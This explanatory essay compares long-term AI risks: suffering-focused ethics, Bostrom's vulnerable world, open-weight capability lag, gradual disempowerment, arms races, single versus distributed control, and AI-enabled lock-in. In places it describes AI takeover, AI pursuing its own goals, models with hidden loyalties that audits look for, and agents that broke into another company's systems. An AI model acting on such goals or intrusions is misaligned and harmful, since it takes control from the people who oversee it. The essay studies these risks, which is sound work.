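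A defender could apply the extra weight only to suffering that people do not choose and get nothing in return for. DiGiovanni describes s-risks as involving involuntary suffering, and mentions a "minimal morality" that makes us responsible for avoiding terrible outcomes for beings who get no compensating benefits. On this view, the runner's suffering gets no extra weight, but the camps are still an outrage, because nothing that happens in the capital compensates the prisoners.

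But the view is then partly about who suffers, which Ord suspects was always the source of its appeal. To test this, he asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose to help the wretched person cares at least partly about helping the worst off, and one can care about that without giving suffering any special weight.

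### A sequence of slightly milder pains

The case of the thorn doesn't refute threshold views, and they fit what many people feel about the worst atrocities. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord feels the same horror but distrusts the comparison, because people feel much the same about a million victims as about a billion. He offers an argument that doesn't depend on imagining such numbers.

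Suppose there are 1,000 levels of pain, from a pinprick at level 1 to extreme agony at level 1,000, with a barely noticeable difference between neighbors. If each level is at most twice as bad as the one below, agony is at most 2⁹⁹⁹ times as bad as a pinprick, which is a finite number with 301 digits. Adding victims keeps the total finite too, since a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one. If a happy year outweighs a pinprick and happiness keeps adding up, then enough happy years must outweigh a million people in agony, so there is no threshold beyond which happiness cannot outweigh suffering.

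According to Ord, anyone who defends this view has to accept one of three gaps. The first is that one level of pain could be infinitely worse than the level just below it. The second, which hardly anyone would choose, is that one extra pinprick could make things infinitely worse. The third is that there is some small amount of value that no further happiness, however great, could add to the world.

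The first gap has some appeal if the threshold is the point where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would give up anything to stop it. But if pain becomes unbearable at level 600, the view implies that a trillion people suffering at level 599 is better than one person suffering at level 600, though they could barely tell the two pains apart. Saying that the threshold is blurry doesn't help either. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that level 400 falls below it still has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about something infinitely bad. If they multiply probability by badness, they have to treat level 400 as though it were above the threshold.

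The third gap is less strange than it sounds, because it amounts to the ceiling on goodness that MacAskill and Assadi discuss. If each person in agony makes the world worse by 1 unit, and all possible happiness makes it better by at most 100, then no amount of happiness can outweigh 101 people in agony, even though there is no jump in the sequence of pains. DiGiovanni, citing Vinding, says that roughly this view is common: people think another miserable life is equally bad however many there are already, while additional happy lives matter less and less.

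This reply has a drawback too. If agony is a billion times as bad as a pinprick, then 101 billion pinpricks, about thirteen for each person now alive, would also outweigh all possible happiness. A defender can reduce the problem by assuming a much larger ratio, or replace the threshold with a weighted view that has a very large k. Someone with a k of a million would still rank most cruel dystopias far below extinction, but could ignore a small enough chance of one, which nobody with a strict threshold can do.

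### Why its defenders don't try to cause extinction

The researchers who have made s-risks their priority deny that preferring an empty world to a likely dystopia is a reason to welcome human extinction. One reason is that killing every human would probably not empty the world. Knutsson points out that more wild animals might then suffer, another technological species might evolve, and humans would no longer be there to help. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. AI is more likely to kill everyone, but it might then settle space and create far more suffering minds than humans ever did. Tomasik expects that even the paperclip-making AI described earlier would run experiments on sentient creatures. An AI takeover that kills everyone is therefore a poor substitute for the empty world in the table.

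Aliens could colonize space if Earth does not. Tomasik supposes that colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and colonization by aliens or by forces without compassion would cause 1 unit. If there is an even chance that humans lose control of how Earth's colonists behave, the expected suffering from sending them is 0.75 units. If Earth sends no colonists, the expected suffering equals the probability that aliens come instead, so sending none is better only if that probability is below 75 percent. Tomasik thinks it probably is, but his inputs are guesses and he remains uncertain.

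His main reason for restraint is that other people care intensely about survival. He expects the people who develop the technology to end up with most of the power, so suffering reducers who fought them would almost certainly lose. They would also risk making concern about suffering as disreputable as the Nazis made eugenics. He proposes a bargain in which the others may spread into space if they give more weight to preventing suffering there, for example by not seeding planets with wildlife and not simulating minds in pain. Both sides would also save the resources they now waste opposing each other, as when one lobbies for space exploration and the other against it.

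Bargaining alone would be a weak safeguard, since someone with Smart's weapon would not need to bargain. Althaus and Gloor add that other people's values are often legitimate in their own right and that moral uncertainty is a reason to preserve humanity's options. They want suffering reducers to complement efforts to ensure survival by "taking care of the things that could go wrong". These arguments explain why people with suffering-focused views can work with people who want humanity to last forever, though they do not change what pure negative utilitarianism implies about Smart's ruler.

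In practice, people who hold this view look for ways to improve the futures in which people survive. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI designed to shut itself down after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would keep suffering from lasting longer than that. A disaster shelter would make extinction less likely but might do little to reduce suffering. Althaus and Gloor worry that survivors who rebuilt from one might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than people have now.

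Work on making AI follow human intentions is harder to judge. DiGiovanni thinks it could prevent an indifferent AI from using suffering minds as tools, but could also give a cruel person a more obedient machine. An AI that almost shared human values might be more dangerous than one that ignored them, because a small mistake could reverse its goals. In one harmless case at OpenAI, a bug trained a language model to favor outputs that people had rated badly instead of avoiding them. DiGiovanni considers research on helping AI systems cooperate a safer choice, because they might otherwise create suffering to threaten one another.

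## The view that uncontrolled competition is the greatest danger

A great war seems less bad than tyranny or extinction if the survivors can rebuild. People who fear disorder most reply that whatever caused the war might cause another. Suppose the survivors have a 90 percent chance of regaining everything, but the recovered world has only a 10 percent chance of controlling the dangerous technology before an equally bad war breaks out. Let R be the value of a war with survivors, on a scale where failing to recover is 0 and controlling the technology is 1. Ignoring the good years between wars, R = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9R), so R is about 0.47. If the chance of control is 50 percent, R is about 0.82. If the chance is zero, R is zero too, because civilization will eventually fail to recover from one of the wars.

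If R is close to 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, even someone who thinks tyranny is considerably worse than extinction could favor concentration. To make the strongest case for this view, its proponents therefore have to explain why disorder would keep returning or end in some other permanent loss.

### Destructive power in many hands

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it for revenge or extortion, or just to see what happened. Even if civilization collapsed, the survivors would remember or rediscover the method, and the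 danger would return once they could make sheet glass and generate electricity again.

His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly as a result.

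If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one attack could kill billions, 4,000 potential attackers would be almost as dangerous as 8,000.

He considers two general remedies. The first is extremely effective policing, which would let states intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and alert officers, who can send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The second is strong global governance, which would stop states from using dangerous technology against each other. It could also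 make every state police its own people, since a plague might begin in a single country that refused.

Bostrom analyzes these remedies but doesn't conclude that the world should adopt them, all things considered. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that it could be "game over for political progress" if a harmful ideology captured a world government. Even a surveillance system kept in reserve would carry some of this risk. Requiring several independent parties to consent before its use might make it safer, but he leaves open how well that would work. He sees a reason to prepare early because building the system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning.

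Some critics reply that vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered plague without surveillance. This amounts to saying that black balls are unlikely, because a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilization despite such ordinary defenses. A better objection is that a government with total surveillance could stay in power whether or not it used the system to prevent plagues.

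### How quickly AI capability spreads

Whether AI puts destructive power in many hands depends partly on how soon the public can get the most capable models. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its general capability index by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

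In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model released four months before it. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched one released seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. The two organizations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag has grown again.

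CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, cautions that both CAISI and Epoch's index use simple standard setups instead of the software that models are trained to work with. The lag in real use could be longer or shorter than either suggests.

These figures measure how soon a skill becomes available, not how much harm it does. A model that can break into a test network may fail against a well-defended one, and most people who download it don't want to attack anybody. A high hacking score is also weak evidence of whether a model could help make a pathogen. One result from Epoch AI comes closer to measuring harm. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

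Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so a lag of a few months may be all the time defenders have to prepare.

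### Competition that wears away what people value

Competition can do lasting damage even when nobody wants to hurt anyone. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) calls this a multipolar trap. Competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and those who refuse fall behind. Eventually everybody's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. For example, scientists may spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with others who are doing the same, and none of them can safely stop alone.

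Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain these traps, but that technology would weaken all of them. His critics point out that real competition is seldom so fierce. Wasteful companies often survive for decades, and many people keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. To show that the future will be worse, defenders of his argument need a reason to expect AI to remove this room for waste and honesty.

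*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could take power away from people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. About 60 percent of American economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies would have to use it or lose business to those that did. Workers would lose their wages and much of their power as customers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, while AI companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing its laws. People who had lost economic power would therefore find it harder to regain it through politics.

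This could happen while people were getting richer. Suppose activity directed by people makes up 99 percent of the economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while activity directed by AI systems toward their own goals makes up the other 1 percent and grows by 10 percent a year. After about 70 years, the human part would have grown nearly eightfold, but the AI-directed part would have overtaken it. After 140 years, the human part would be only about 1 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could even end in extinction.

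A government that acted early could tax AI profits and give every citizen a share. This would protect citizens' incomes better than their influence, because people who live on payments can't threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. But they are forecasting how institutions that have always depended on human labor would behave without it, and there is little evidence about this.

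Ending competition wouldn't fully solve this problem either. A single world ruler would be under less pressure to replace people with AI, but could still do without them.

### Races and pre-emptive attacks

Competition can also lead to a war that almost nobody wants. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower could be confident of destroying all of the other's in a first attack. Bostrom suggests that if submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked in a crisis out of fear that the other was about to. He notes that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing already threaten to weaken nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

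Building AI can create a similar problem. Suppose a company believes that launching its system now has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but that if it waits, a more reckless rival will launch one with a 30 percent risk. The company then has a reason to launch. If the rival believes the same about the company, both will hurry, even if the risk would fall to 1 percent if both waited a year.

Bostrom imagines the builders of the first atomic bomb in much the same position. In his scenario, they calculate a 1 percent chance that the test will ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and need ten more years of study to be sure. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

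*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what states would do if a rival seemed close to decisive superiority in AI. These states would have a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could discourage any state from trying to dominate the others, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages nuclear attack. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. They also want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists.

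The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A state can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It may have to act on poor intelligence about its rival's progress, and the rival may treat the sabotage as the start of a war.

### One controller or several powers

People who agree about these dangers disagree about the remedy. Alexander wants a "Gardener" over the universe, a single power that would protect human values from competition, though he acknowledges that central control risks producing another Stalin. The argument for a single controller is that rivals keep an agreement only while each trusts the others to keep it, whereas a single controller has no one to race against. If competition would eventually destroy everything people value, even a substantial risk of tyranny could be worth taking.

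Others want treaties among several powers and limits on who else can obtain dangerous technology. If each holder of a devastating weapon has an independent 1 percent chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent with 100 holders, about 5 percent with five, and 1 percent with one. Reducing the number from 100 to five removes most of the danger, and going from five to one removes only about four more percentage points. Someone who thinks a single controller would add more than four points to the risk of permanent tyranny, and who considers such tyranny at least as bad as the weapon's use, should prefer five holders to one.

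However, the chances may not be independent. Five powers in an arms race might be much more dangerous than five that trusted each other, which would strengthen the case for a single controller.

Nuclear weapons give some support for limiting the number of holders. Bostrom points out that only nine states have them and that no private group is believed to have had one. But making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded AI model. So limits on AI would probably have to apply before developers release a model, or to other things an attacker needs. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so private buyers would not need their own synthesis machines.

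### Whether competition restrains abusers

One objection is that competition protects people from abuse. Workers can leave a cruel employer, and a dictator whose best engineers emigrate may fall behind his rivals. Removing competition would remove these restraints.

But these checks on abuse work mainly because abusers need the people they mistreat, and a dictator with AI workers and soldiers would not. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst systems relied on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Competition also does little to stop profitable abuse of people who can't leave, such as human trafficking, which persists because it has customers.

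This answers only part of the objection. Even if rival states no longer needed more workers, they could still take in refugees and defend themselves against invasion. Under a single world ruler there would be nowhere to flee. People who fear disorder can accept this and still want to forbid the most dangerous kinds of competition. For example, states could agree to ban the release of AI models that help make pathogens while leaving companies free to compete over medicines.

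## The view that power should be spread because mistakes can then be repaired

People who want many independent powers to control AI usually accept that this would bring more accidents, attacks and wars than a single controller would allow. They accept it because somebody would probably be left to repair the damage each time. A single controller might make far fewer mistakes, but nobody else could correct them. For example, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years because Vietnam invaded and drove them out, though Vietnam was itself a one-party communist state and acted largely for its own reasons.

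### Frequent losses and permanent ones

Suppose ten powers share the world, and each has a 10 percent chance per decade of making a grave mistake. On average, they make one such mistake per decade. Each mistake reduces that decade's value by 10 percent, and the other powers then repair the damage. A single world power would be more careful, with only a 2 percent chance per decade. But nobody could correct a grave mistake it made, so that decade and every later one would be worth nothing.

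Over one century the two worlds do about equally well. If an undamaged decade is worth 1, the ten powers produce 9 and the single power produces, on average, 8.96. Over a thousand years the ten powers produce 90 and the single power averages only about 42, because by then there is an 87 percent chance that it has made its one mistake.

This advantage disappears if the ten powers tend to fail together. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten make a mistake in the same decade is one in ten billion. But a war could draw in all of them, or they might all run their armies on AI from one developer and discover the same flaw at the same moment. Suppose a shared failure has a 3 percent chance per decade and leaves nobody able to rebuild. The ten powers would then produce on average only about 28 over a thousand years, much less than the single power would. The break-even chance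 of shared failure is about 1.7 percent per decade. So on these numbers, spreading power is worthwhile only if a shared failure of the ten is less likely than ruin under the single power.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They expect similar trouble if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, since many applications would then depend on the same model. Having many governments doesn't remove this danger if they all rent their AI from the same supplier.

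Having many powers may also help people notice mistakes, because they can compare the results of different rules. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes this part of her case against central control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she borrows a contrast between "dynamism" and "stasis" from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. Her *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* counts surveillance, licensing and reducing the number of AI projects as stasist policies, and asks for solutions that leave room for decentralized experiments.

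### A government that nobody can leave

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, makes the political version of the argument in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He favors free trade and nearly open borders, and he opposes world government because nobody could emigrate from it. He argues that emigrants have more reason than voters to learn about their options, because an emigrant gets the government he chooses, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Somin also thinks governments improve by watching their rivals, and he credits the example of the West with helping to bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

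Somin allows that a world government might begin as a democracy and even make moving between regions easier, but he worries about how long it would stay democratic. He supposes a 1 percent chance each year that it turns into a dictatorship. Over a century, that makes the chance of dictatorship about 63 percent. Somin gives it as 37 percent, which is the chance that the government would still be a democracy. His assumption therefore supports his argument more strongly than he realized. But the assumption is a guess, and with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance over a century would be under 10 percent.

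He thinks agreements between a few major powers could do most of what people want from a world government. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so they could cut emissions greatly even if every other country refused to help. Partial cooperation might help much less against engineered plagues, which could begin in any country that refused to join.

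### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make this kind of disaster easier to survive without giving anybody more power. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and preferring those that do not depend on a central authority. He called the idea d/acc and first set it out in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, according to the crypto news site Unchained.

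Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that defense and decentralization depend on each other. If people spread power without improving defenses while attacking is easy, they will face a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge for good. Small countries and groups have less need of a protector when they can easily defend themselves. His argument therefore doesn't support spreading dangerous AI first and hoping that defenses follow.

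He also objects to accepting central control for the sake of safety, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is Covid. He suggests that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and he points out that the World Health Organization did not acknowledge for years that the virus was airborne. Nobody has established where the virus came from, but the error about airborne spread illustrates his point. Many countries relied on one authority and so repeated its mistake, while scientists outside the organization could see it was wrong and say so.

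### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies are meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities in a few hands, for example by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience instead, which they define, following earlier writers, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They object that nonproliferation protects people only until a model leaks or a rival learns to build one, and that it distracts from the defenses people would then need. Their follow-up essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the policy.

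Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why such limits become less effective over time. The cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by monitoring large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

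She would use the delay before a capability spreads (the "adaptation buffer") to secure power grids, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She also supports keeping the newest models private for a while, because this lengthens the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which become less feasible as more developers appear.

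Society may have too little time to adapt before advanced AI becomes widely available. Toner described the lag between the best private models and openly available ones as months or years, but the 2026 estimates for open-weight models range from four to seven months. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the US government has a poor record on the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she does not claim that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

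Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They call three of the groups "no regret" policies because they should help however AI develops. These policies include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group includes open models, more competition between developers and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course.

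It isn't clear how anyone could reverse the spread of AI once people had downloaded the models. A commenter on Toner's newsletter worried that a world that had let AI proliferate might be unable to restrict it again. If so, spreading AI would be irreversible too, and anyone who values being able to correct mistakes should hesitate before doing it. A single controller could at least release its models later, though it might never want to.

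Narayanan and Kapoor also reject expected value calculations that need a probability of catastrophe, because there are no past cases or precise models from which to estimate one. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions prove wrong. Their first three groups pass this test fairly easily. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, open models fail it, because such models could do great harm if superintelligence arrives.

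Someone can also want strong defenses without wanting to spread power. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached the right policy for the wrong reason. According to the critique, AI is so unusual that the West must not slow work on its defenses while adversaries improve their attacks, and must keep control of the technology's direction.

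### The contest to become the controller

Comparing a divided world with one that already has a single controller leaves out how that controller gained power. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and that a single dominant country would remove the risk of war between great powers. But it warns that the struggle to reach that position could make powerful actors more willing to take risks and to attack one another.

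Countries would gamble because the loser could expect to live under its rival forever, whereas coming second in an ordinary economic race leaves a country only a little poorer than the winner. A country facing permanent rule by its rival might prefer to sabotage the rival's data centers and risk a war. Suppose a settled single controller would be worth 0.9 and a divided world 0.8, while a war over who becomes the controller would leave a world worth 0.2. If an attempt to establish a single controller has a 15 percent chance of causing that war and otherwise succeeds, its expected value is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.795. Keeping the world divided is then slightly better than making the attempt, even though a single controller would be better once in place.

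Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the United States to race for a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits on its AI. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If limits are necessary, he would rather impose them on everyone equally. In case AI becomes dangerous before defenses are ready, he suggests a way to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each signature would apply to every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

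A ruler could do much less with this switch than with a monopoly on AI, because he could not turn off his rivals' chips while keeping his own running. But any of the three bodies could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would give each of them considerable bargaining power. Buterin regards the switch only as a stopgap, because he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do now.

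People who favor a single controller can reply that the contest for control has already begun and that someone may win it no matter what anyone recommends. If so, it makes more sense to care about who wins than to object to the contest. Warnings about concentrated power can also make the contest worse. 80,000 Hours points out that people who believe everyone else is trying to seize power may try to seize it first.

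### Measures that reduce more than one risk

Some precautions are useful whether power ends up concentrated or spread. An alignment audit examines an AI system for hidden goals, including a secret loyalty to the person who had it built. 80,000 Hours notes that audits make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a system's objectives, which reduces the risk of both human and AI takeovers.

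People can support such a measure without agreeing on how bad tyranny is. In the earlier worked example, diffusion carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and a 2 percent risk of permanent dystopia. If audits cut each risk by one percentage point, making a flourishing future two points more likely, expected value would rise by 0.02 − 0.01L, where L is the value of a permanent dystopia. The gain is positive for any L below 2, and L can't sensibly exceed 1, the value of a flourishing future.

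Other precautions only shift the risk of a power grab from one group to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it may make it easier for an official. Audits could have the same problem if a single ministry chose the auditors and kept their findings secret. Sharing the findings with a legislature and outside experts would reduce this risk.

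### Engineered pandemics

Mistakes are hardest to repair when they release a disease that spreads faster than anyone can respond. If one of ten independent countries ruins its economy, the other nine can help it recover, but if a laboratory in one of them releases a contagious pathogen, the other nine may soon have it too. In this case, spreading power among more countries increases the number of places where a pandemic could start.

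Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker with advice from an AI model still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI.

Buterin imagines how the defense might work in 2042 after a virus is released. Pocket air testers can detect the new virus the day after scientists sequence it, and ordinary medical facilities can make a vaccine within weeks. Air filters already slow the spread of disease. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies away in two months.

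The arithmetic is plausible for some diseases. Suppose filters have reduced the number of people each patient infects to 2. If 60 percent of patients isolate before infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If filters reduced the number only to 3, the average would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing. A virus that spread unnoticed for weeks could infect many people before testers knew what to look for.

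Defenses would also have to work nearly every time. In the earlier example of 100 holders of a devastating weapon, there was about a 63 percent chance that at least one would use it. If the weapon were a pathogen, defenses that stopped 99 percent of releases from becoming disasters would cut the chance of a disaster to about 1 percent, the same as for a single holder with no defenses. Defenses that stopped 90 percent would leave a chance of nearly 10 percent. Attackers can also study the defenses and design a pathogen to get past them, and one success might then be easy to repeat.

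Much depends on having these defenses in place before the capability spreads. The first Covid vaccines were authorized about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, a record. Until vaccines take weeks and most buildings filter their air, someone who wants to spread AI power widely has good reason to make an exception for models that can help design a pathogen.

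## How long a locked-in regime would last and how bad it would be

People who want to spread power accept frequent damage because they fear a tyranny that nobody could ever end. No such tyranny has existed yet. Russell took comfort from this in 1958, but Hook replied that a communist world government would have no free rivals to help bring it down. Whether past dictatorships are a good guide to one that controls advanced AI depends on why they fell.

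### How dictatorships have ended

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but military defeat ended it after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, though the party stayed in control. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian rule was short-lived by nature or only by luck. If it was luck, later tyrants could learn from these failures.

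Caplan thinks such a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because new leaders have to believe in the system as firmly as the old ones did. This is hard to ensure while freer countries exist. In a 2005 preview of the chapter on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals. But what those leaders see there may destroy their faith in the system.

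A ruler's supporters may also abandon him. Tunisia's dictator, Zine Ben Ali, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protests, and officers and officials who had supported him helped move the country toward democracy. In Egypt, by contrast, the regime survived Anwar Sadat's assassination because Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, quickly took over.

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as over when the rules about who can lead it change, so the Iranian clerics' seizure of power from the Shah ended a regime but Mubarak's succession did not. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About half the time, the regime survived the leader's ouster.

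Monarchies had about a 2 percent chance of falling in any year, and military regimes about 13 percent. The table shows what those rates would imply if they never changed, along with two much lower rates invented for comparison.

| Yearly chance of falling | Time until it has probably fallen | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | Practically none | Practically none |
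| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | About 2 in a billion | Practically none |
| 0.1% (invented) | 690 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.0001% (invented) | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

A permanent regime would have to be thousands of times more stable than a typical monarchy. But every ruler in the data set needed human soldiers and officials, and none ruled the world. So the figures are a good reason to doubt that an ordinary dictatorship could last forever, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an automated one could.

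More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. If each world dictatorship lasted 50 years on average and each collapse had an even chance of leading to freedom, tyranny would last about a century on average. That would be dreadful for the people who lived through it, but their descendants would still have nearly all of the future ahead of them.

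### Caplan's 5 percent

Caplan put a 5 percent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting for at least another thousand. In his account of the estimate on Econlib, he admits to the "complexity and guesswork" involved. The number is his overall judgment after considering how totalitarian states fell and what might have saved them, and he didn't calculate it from a model or from data on past regimes.

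In his chapter, Caplan lowers his 5 percent estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall figure would imply about a one in five chance that the world's countries merge into one. In his view, nearly all the danger therefore comes from political unification, and he worries that exaggerated fears of other disasters could bring it about.

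The estimate probably gives AI very little weight. Caplan wrote in 2008 that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, though the book had a chapter on AI. Yet he had also said that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and an AI system that can run indefinitely could help solve that problem. By his reasoning, the estimate should rise if such systems become possible.

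Caplan also sets a lower standard than permanence. Russell could accept his 5 percent and still say that people would eventually recover.

### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make far longer lock-ins technically possible. Institutions built on it could preserve detailed goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper does not predict that anyone will build such institutions.

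Their argument begins with the preservation of goals. A founder can leave a constitution, but later judges will interpret it, and they may not read it as he intended. With AI, he could in effect preserve the judge along with the text. Ten thousand years later, the government could restart an exact copy of the system he had trained and ask it how he would have handled a new problem, even if none of his heirs shared his beliefs.

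The stored system must not decay. Computers can guard against this by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one in a million chance of damage between daily checks. The chance that two are damaged on the same day is about three in a trillion. Over a million years, the chance of failure is about 0.1 percent, and a few more copies would make it negligible. If the copies are far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe could destroy them all.

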